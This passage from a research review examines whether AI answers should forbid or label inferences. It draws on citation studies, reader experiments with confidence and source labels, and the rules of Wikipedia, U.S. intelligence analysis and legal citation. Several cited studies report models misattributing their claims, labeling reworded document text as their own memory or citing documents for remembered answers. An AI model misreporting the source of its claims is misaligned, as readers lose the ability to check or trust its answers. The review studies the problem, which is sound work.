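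To produce training examples, the researchers had the model write several passages from memory and used the share that contained the right answer as the confidence it should state. After training, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 75.6% of questions when the documents lacked the answer but the model knew it, up from 57.3% with a prompt alone. In the same setting, its stated confidence differed from the actual share of fully correct passages by about nine percentage points on average.

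The models' labels were not always accurate. On questions that the documents answered but the model could not answer alone, some references marked as the model's own knowledge contained the answer, so the model had apparently reworded a document and labeled it as memory. Training reduced the rate of such references from 14.3% to 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% for the 70B model. Models also cited their own knowledge more often when a document implied the answer without stating it, so some answers labeled as memory may have been inferred from the document.

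The opposite error, citing a document for something remembered, may be harder to detect. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for it by replacing a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original number must have remembered it. Across six open models with at most 14 billion parameters, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases where they could tell which source the answer came from. Models gave the original date more often when the false one was further from it. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the remembered answers carried a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

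Software can't yet add the missing label afterward. Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods, including their own detector, which gave more false warnings than correct ones even at its best setting. The detector mostly recognized what a model knew, which doesn't reliably show what the model used. Of 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made from memory, 191 followed the altered passage instead.

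Human annotators also had trouble with these labels. When three of them judged whether 120 answers came from memory or from the passages, pairwise agreement was only 0.49 to 0.60 (kappa). Many of the disputed answers fit an unexpected pattern in Qwen2.5-14B's output. In about a quarter of all cases, the model gave the false number from the passage, added the number from its memory, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The automatic test counted these answers as based on the passage, while the annotators often attributed them to memory. Such an answer is better for a reader than either label, because it includes both the source's number and the model's own.

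A designer can avoid judging the text by recording how each statement was produced. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a system in which software tags each claim as the model's own knowledge, retrieved, inferred or told by the user, according to which part of the program produced it. The tag limits how firmly the system may state the claim, so an inferred claim always comes with a hedge. The only real model tested was the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the planned check of whether the tags helped failed.

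The approach also requires a system with separate parts whose outputs can be recorded. If a calculator divides the visit totals, software can label the result "calculated" with certainty. When a language model writes a whole paragraph in one pass, the same process produces quotations, remembered facts and inferences, so someone still has to judge which is which.

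## Reader studies and professional rules: forbidding or labeling inference

Even correct labels on inferences help readers only if they act on them. The label on "Visits rose by 12.5%" should lead a careful reader to look up the two totals. If readers ignore the labels, or assume that unlabeled sentences need no checking, a system that never infers might serve them better.

### The case for forbidding

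Errors of inference are harder to see than errors of quotation, since a model can quote two annual reports accurately and still divide by the wrong total. The citations then make the answer look reliable to a reader who only glances at them.

Labels don't solve this if the model leaves some of them out. If a model labeled inferences at the rate GPT-4o recognized them in the TROVE dataset, it would label four of the nine inferences in an answer, and the other five would look like reports of what the sources state. Newer models may do better, but as long as a system misses some inferences, its labels give readers a reason not to check the ones it missed.

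Experiments with other kinds of label suggest that readers put more trust in content that has no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that people often treat content without a warning as verified and rate it as more accurate. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people judged claims in posts whose images were either AI-generated or human-made. When the AI images were labeled, people believed fewer of the false claims that came with them, but also doubted more of the true ones. They believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images, which had no label. They kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong.

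A ban on inference avoids the problem because every sentence has the same status. It is also easier to enforce, because a program can test whether each sentence occurs in a source but can't reliably test whether a model has labeled all its inferences.

### The case for labeling

If a model is forbidden to infer, readers have to draw conclusions themselves, and the quotations may not give them enough information to do so. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw three retrieved paragraphs accepted fewer of the lists and summaries than people who had the full article. The researchers tentatively suggest that people rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm from the excerpts. If so, a system that only quotes can leave readers doubting a conclusion that its sources support.

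A system can also suggest a conclusion without stating it. Suppose a county has five library branches, and a quote-only system answers "Are the county's libraries growing?" by quoting figures for only the four where visits rose. Every quotation is exact, and most readers will conclude that the libraries are growing. If the system had to write "visits rose at most branches", a reader could ask how many branches there are and notice that one is missing.

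The system makes some inferences before it quotes anything. To pick the right staff profile, it has to infer that the Ruth Hale in the profile is the library's director. A quote-only rule doesn't prevent that inference, and it gives the system nowhere to disclose it.

Sarkar and colleagues warn that a plain verdict of "supported" may discourage readers from asking how the sources support a claim. Labeling inferences could instead direct readers to the claims that most need checking. This assumes that readers will check labeled claims more carefully, which experiments can test.

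### How readers respond to labels

The experiments below tested labels for confidence, sources, verified claims or AI authorship. None tested a label that marks a sentence as the model's own inference, so their evidence on such labels is indirect.

The largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was wrong in half of the conditions. Some screenshots had no indicator, some had source icons, and others expressed high or low confidence in words or as a percentage.

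Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average ratings for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Answers | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Marked as low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct | 3.77 |
| Incorrect | 3.62 |

The randomly assigned indicator made as much difference as whether the answer was true, though both differences were small. The indicator's effect didn't depend significantly on whether the answer was right, so a misleading label affected people about as much as an accurate one. People saw only a still image and couldn't open any sources, so the experiment measured first impressions and provides little evidence about how people check answers.

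Readers may misunderstand such labels. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. An inference label could cause similar confusion, since "inferred" might mean "logically proved" to one reader and "guessed" to another.

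In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. Readers also clicked more and spent longer on answers with references, so references encouraged both checking and unwarranted trust.

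Highlighting the model's uncertainty had the opposite effects. Readers trusted these answers less, clicked less and spent less time on them than on plain AI answers. This is the most discouraging result for anyone hoping that labels will direct attention to doubtful sentences, because it suggests that readers may respond to a warning by dismissing the answer.

Li and Aral's design can't show that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, as they claim, because no reader saw only the highlights for high confidence. Some readers saw only orange highlights, which marked low confidence, and others saw orange together with green, which marked high confidence. Trust fell less when green was present, so marking the reliable parts may offset some of the loss.

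Labels for AI authorship give readers even less information about a particular claim. Earlier experiments on their effect had conflicting results, possibly because many relied on volunteers who don't represent the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults and found that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of an article but had limited broader effects. If an inference label worked the same way, it would lower trust in both sound and unsound conclusions.

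### Labels that show evidence

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared an authorship label with a display of how many claims in a text had been verified, such as "5/5". The 81 participants each rated three short academic texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

| What readers saw | Fabricated texts | True texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 |
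| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Display of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without help, readers couldn't tell true texts from invented ones. The display produced a gap of more than four points, but the researchers had set it by hand so that it was always right. The result therefore shows that people will follow such a display, and they probably wouldn't know when to stop following a wrong one. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the only fabricated text shown with the display was about matcha tea, while other conditions used other topics.

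The evidence so far suggests that the display works but the scoring program behind it does not. Zhang and colleagues tested the real program separately on 200 answers, 41 of them wrong. Given a right answer and a wrong one chosen at random, it would score the right one higher only about 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Counting supporting sources alone did no better than chance, because many sources repeat popular misconceptions.

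A more ambitious design lets readers examine the evidence for themselves. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that opens up a cited sentence in steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. For each claim, colored bars show how many excerpts support or contradict it, and whether each source provides the evidence itself or cites another work for it.
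3. The reader can open an excerpt in the original paper, next to a short explanation of how it bears on the claim.
4. If the excerpt relies on another work, the reader can open passages from that work too.

Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes examining one claim with this tool and ten minutes on another with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers and links to passages. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A doctoral student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims.

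| Average grade for the rewritten claim | Attribution gradients | ChatDOC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specific evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Faithful to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Factually correct | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Amount of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. Eight participants wrote a revision that took account of both supporting and contradicting evidence, six of them with the new tool. One participant said that with ChatDOC she had to think of the contrary questions herself.

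Participants also remembered more after using the new tool. They correctly answered 51% of questions about whether certain findings had appeared in their sources, compared with 17% after using ChatDOC. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is biased, because they chose the findings from their own tool's list of evidence.

This is good evidence that people can understand a contested claim better when they can see the evidence for and against it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The participants read papers regularly and had been told to examine the claim, and they opened a median of 20 excerpts, which few people would do for a question of their own. The pipeline also needed some human help and was too slow for a commercial search engine. The researchers tested the tool as a whole, so it is unclear how much the labels for support and contradiction contributed.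 The tool uses only sources that the original answer cites, so it can't correct a one-sided search.

### Wikipedia: no new conclusions

Three professions have long-standing rules for conclusions that go beyond their sources. The strictest is Wikipedia's no original research policy. An editor may not combine statements A and B, whether from different sources or from different parts of the same source, to imply a conclusion C that neither states. "A and B, therefore C" is acceptable only if a reliable source has already published that argument about the subject of the article.

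The policy also covers conclusions that an editor only hints at. Its example is the sentence that the United Nations aims to maintain international peace, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world". Both halves may have good sources, but together they imply that the UN has failed. Changing "but" to "and" and adding "only" before "160 wars" implies the opposite. A program that compares words with a source could not enforce this part of the rule, because the problem is how the facts are arranged.

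Routine calculations are exempt if editors agree that the result is correct and meaningful. Converting units or working out a person's age is almost always fine, and an editor may show the calculation in a footnote. So "visits rose by 12.5%" would probably be allowed. But editors can't compare statistics from sources that use different methods, so they couldn't include this figure if the library had changed how it counts visitors.

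Wikipedia's rules suit an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Readers can't judge an anonymous editor's expertise, but they can look up a published source. The rules also prevent editors from using their own analysis to promote a view that hardly anyone holds. Wikipedia can wait for somebody else to publish a conclusion. Waiting usually won't help a person who asks an AI system about two annual reports, because nobody may ever publish a comparison of them.

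Deciding what counts as a new conclusion is difficult. Under the policy, editors should summarize sources in their own words without changing the meaning, but people can disagree about where a summary ends and an interpretation begins. Editors settle such disputes by discussion, and Wikipedia has a noticeboard for them.

That method depends on people having time to review each other's work. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned text generated by language models from new and existing articles, with narrow exceptions such as suggested refinements to an editor's own writing. According to the new rule, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". The editor who proposed the rule also cited volume, saying in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) that an AI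 agent can disrupt the site around the clock on a scale no human editor can match. The ban reflects experienced editors' opinion of the text they have had to clean up, but it doesn't measure how often models draw unsupported conclusions.

### Intelligence analysis: separating information from judgment

Governments employ intelligence analysts to draw conclusions that no source states, so analysts can't follow Wikipedia's rule. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets U.S. standards for intelligence analysis, therefore requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is something they suppose to frame or support an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

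Almost any inference needs some unstated premise, so the directive also gives a practical rule for which assumptions to state. It requires analysts to state an assumption when it is central to the argument or bridges an important gap in the information, and to explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. In the library example, they would state the assumption that both documents describe the same Ruth Hale, but not the assumption that civil engineers are people.

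These standards exist largely because of the intelligence failure over Iraq. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate stated as fact that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. This was a judgment, and it was false. A Senate committee reported in 2004 that analysts had built some assessments on earlier judgments without carrying the uncertainty forward, so the uncertainty grew with each step but did not appear in the text. Congress wrote the distinction between intelligence and judgment into law the same year.

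Labels of this kind don't help with assumptions that nobody notices. The committee also found that analysts all presumed Iraq had active weapons programs, and people seldom think to label what everyone around them believes. Labels can also be hard to word clearly. The directive ties "likely" to a probability of 55% to 80% and tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed had much the same trouble with a single percentage.

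### Legal citation: one word for an inference

American lawyers mark inferences with a signal, a word or phrase in front of the citation. Under the *Bluebook*, the most widely used citation guide, a lawyer uses no signal if the cited authority directly states the proposition. "See" means that the authority clearly supports the proposition but doesn't state it, so the reader has to make an inference. "Cf." introduces an authority that supports a different but similar proposition, and the guide strongly recommends adding a short explanation in parentheses. "But see" introduces an authority that clearly supports the opposite.

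The system takes up very little space and shows a busy judge how directly an authority supports a claim. Omitting a signal also has a definite meaning. A lawyer who leaves out "see" is claiming that the court stated the point itself, and an opponent who looks up the case can expose the mistake.

However, "see" doesn't show what the inferential step is or how large it is. Lawyers can also disagree about whether a case directly states something or only clearly supports it. The 1996 edition extended "see" to direct statements, and the 2000 edition restored the older distinction, so a "see" in an article from 1998 may not mark an inference. A general reader of an AI answer would be even less likely to know what such a word meant.

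Here is how the three sets of rules would probably treat the conclusions from the library documents:

| Conclusion | Wikipedia | Intelligence directive | Legal citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits rose by 12.5% | Allowed as a routine calculation | Allowed, with any change in counting methods explained | "See", with both reports |
| The director trained as a civil engineer | Forbidden on a literal reading, unless a source connects the two documents | Allowed, with the assumption about her name | "See", with both documents |
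| The council did not discuss closure in 2025 | Forbidden | A judgment, with a likelihood and a note that the minutes stop in June | No signal fits, since no document supports the claim for July to December |
| The county's libraries are growing | Forbidden | A judgment, with "growing" defined | "See" or "cf.", with an explanation |

These rules show that people who depend on written evidence have found stated facts and inferences worth distinguishing, but not that a model will apply the distinction correctly or that untrained readers will benefit from it. Each profession also has people who catch violations, such as other editors, supervisors, opposing lawyers and judges, and an AI system that uses only the labels has none of that checking.

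### What one developer tells its models

OpenAI publishes a guide for developers who want its models to cite sources. Its sample instructions tell the model to cite only sources that "directly support the cited text", and to cite all of them if several materially support a statement. If sources conflict, the model should cite both sides and describe the disagreement. It must not interpret sources selectively, and one version of the instructions also forbids citing outside knowledge.

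These instructions are unclear about whether the model should cite sources for derived statements. On a strict reading, neither annual report directly supports "visits rose by 12.5%", so the model should leave the sentence without a citation. On a looser reading, both reports materially support it, so the model should cite both. The guide has no instruction to mark the sentence as a calculation, show the formula or state an assumption.

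The guide is mainly about citation format, and a model may well explain its inferences without being told to. But developers who copy the sample text will not get a model that treats inferences consistently. The guide advises developers who write their own instructions to specify what the model should do when support is missing, and they could add a rule for inferences there.

### Between a ban and a label

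A designer could permit only certain kinds of inference, as Wikipedia does with arithmetic. This is appealing because software can perform or check these steps. But a calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, so a rule that allows calculations should require the model to show the formula and what each input measures. When the documents don't mention an event, the rule could let the model say so, but not conclude that the event didn't happen.

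Another option is to set stricter rules where mistakes do more harm. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. Sarkar and colleagues expect fields such as law and medicine to differ in which kinds of inference they accept.

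Forbidding inference may do the most harm where the stakes are highest. A patient given only the relevant lines of a guideline has to work out which conditions apply, and may do it worse than the model would, though the same lines could be enough for a doctor. The stakes also depend on what the reader intends to do, and the system often has no information about that. A question about library visits may come from a pupil writing an essay or an official deciding which branch to close.

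A third policy permits an inference if the system labels it, shows all the evidence behind it and states the main assumption. If the system can't do this, it shows the quotations and leaves out the conclusion. This policy resembles the intelligence directive but also lets readers open the evidence. It fits the results for attribution gradients better than a label alone would, but it makes answers longer and still depends on the model identifying its own inferences.

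Designers could reduce that dependence by labeling quotations instead of inferences. Software can confirm that a sentence is an exact quotation, so it could label those sentences and present everything else as the model's own words. A missing label would then make readers more careful, whereas a missing inference label makes them less careful. The EEG study of AI-generated faces similarly suggests that labeling both human-made and AI-generated content could make unlabeled items less ambiguous. However, an accurate paraphrase would look the same as a doubtful conclusion, so readers would still need the evidence, and preferably the main assumption, to tell them apart.
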